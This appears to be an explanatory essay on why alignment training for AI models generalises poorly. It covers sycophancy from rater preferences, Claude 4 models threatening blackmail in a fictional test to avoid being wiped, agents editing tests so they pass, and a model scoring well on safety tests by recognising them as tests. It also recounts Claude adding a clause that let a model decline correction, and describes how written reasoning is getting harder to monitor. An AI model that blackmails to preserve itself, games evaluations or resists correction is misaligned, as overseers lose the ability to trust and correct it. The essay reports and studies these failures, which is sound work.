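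But a rating measures what the rater liked at the time, and people like flattery. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a poor business plan, and raters prefer a flattering answer to a frank one 55 per cent of the time. The flattering answer scores only 0.2 points higher. But the next stage of training favours whatever scores highest, so a slight preference among the raters can become a strong habit in the model. Researchers call this fault sycophancy. Engineers usually penalise the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, which weakens the habit but does not reverse it.

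Lanier's remark about Turing's test applies here. A high rating may mean the answer was good or the rater was easy to please. For example, a rater who never opens the test files will see ten passes and approve.

### Examples and reasons

By 2025 companies were giving their models tools and letting them act on their own, which exposed another weakness of this training. In one test with a fictional scenario, a Claude model reads a company's email and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced these threats mainly to a gap in training, because nearly all the examples that taught those models to behave well were ordinary chats in which the model had no tools.

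Researchers at Anthropic gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, several kinds of extra training. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near copies of the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Near copies, with good behaviour and good reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
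| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The result for the plain near copies is surprising, because in every example the model had passed up a very similar chance to misbehave. The researchers also tried choosing examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for training on human ratings. That worked even worse, apparently because the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations.

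In the advice examples, a user faces the ethical dilemma and the model only discusses it. Training on these examples carried over from conversation to action, although it used a small fraction of the data. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated check of the model's behaviour. Training on near copies of the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on that kind of broader check.

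Good scores on safety tests can be misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly on near copies of a blackmail test, and the released model hardly ever resorted to blackmail in that test. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that Sonnet 4.5 scored zero for misalignment on Anthropic's tests partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers altered its internal workings to weaken that recognition, its misalignment rate rose to about 8 per cent.

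Correct examples can fail because they show what to do without showing why. A model that learns not to blackmail Kyle may have learned to respect people, to obey the company or to avoid one particular trap. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this ambiguity by giving pairs of models identical training in how to behave. In some pairs, the two models ended up with different values because they had first been trained on different documents about the behaviour their makers intended.

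Anthropic has written such a document for its own models, *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The model's blackmail rate in a test fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The researchers think that, before this training, the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in science fiction. It behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude.

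If they are right, stories about murderous machines have made software worse, though not in the way Lanier meant. The explanation also counts against the early theory of Friendly AI. *What is Friendly AI?* said that Hollywood was all wrong about hostile AIs, because human malice would not appear in a program by itself. It did not predict that companies would train AI systems on human writing, in which malice is easy to find.

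Progress since May has been limited. On 3 December, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying its training works, which makes the admission credible, but the team offers other ways of finding faults and so has some reason to stress the limits of training.

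Lindsey's statement is consistent with the May results, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that some methods carried over badly. The researchers do not claim that their best methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. Those methods might therefore do little to stop the agent that edits tests.

### When people cannot check

The theory of Friendly AI predicted failures like the edited tests and the flattering answers, in which a system does what earns the reward instead of what people wanted. It is less clear that the problem must get harder as AI improves, because more capable models understand people better, and Anthropic's later models did better on the company's tests than Claude 4.

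Most present failures are also easy to notice and undo. A programmer who spots the altered tests can restore the old ones in seconds. Once researchers can measure a fault, even AI agents can help correct it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

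Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to write training texts that would make a model accept correction even in extreme cases. Without being asked, Claude added a clause that let the model decline to carry out changes it found abhorrent. Lundqvist found the clause only after the experiment had failed and Claude had answered questions about why. This is one user's anecdote, and the clause may have been a careless mistake, but the fault resembles the one in Lanier's word processor and was harder to spot.

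In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones. One reason to worry is that current methods depend on people, or on tests that people trust, to tell good behaviour from bad. *Returning to ARC* reports that even people optimistic about preventing malicious behaviour through monitoring or changes in training usually expect these techniques to fail eventually, when people cannot recognise malicious behaviour even after someone has pointed it out. Nobody knows how capable an AI would have to be for that to happen.

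Checking an AI by reading its written reasoning is already getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Usability work offers little help here, because it relies on users to notice when something has gone wrong. Lanier knew he had not wanted Word to change his typing. But a patient who takes a drug that an AI designed, or a company that uses an AI to train its successor, may be satisfied with a result that is badly wrong. Researchers can simulate this situation by asking people without medical training to supervise an AI on medical questions and then having doctors check the answers. If the supervisors approve many wrong answers, the method of supervision has failed. This test works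 only while some doctors still know more than the AI.
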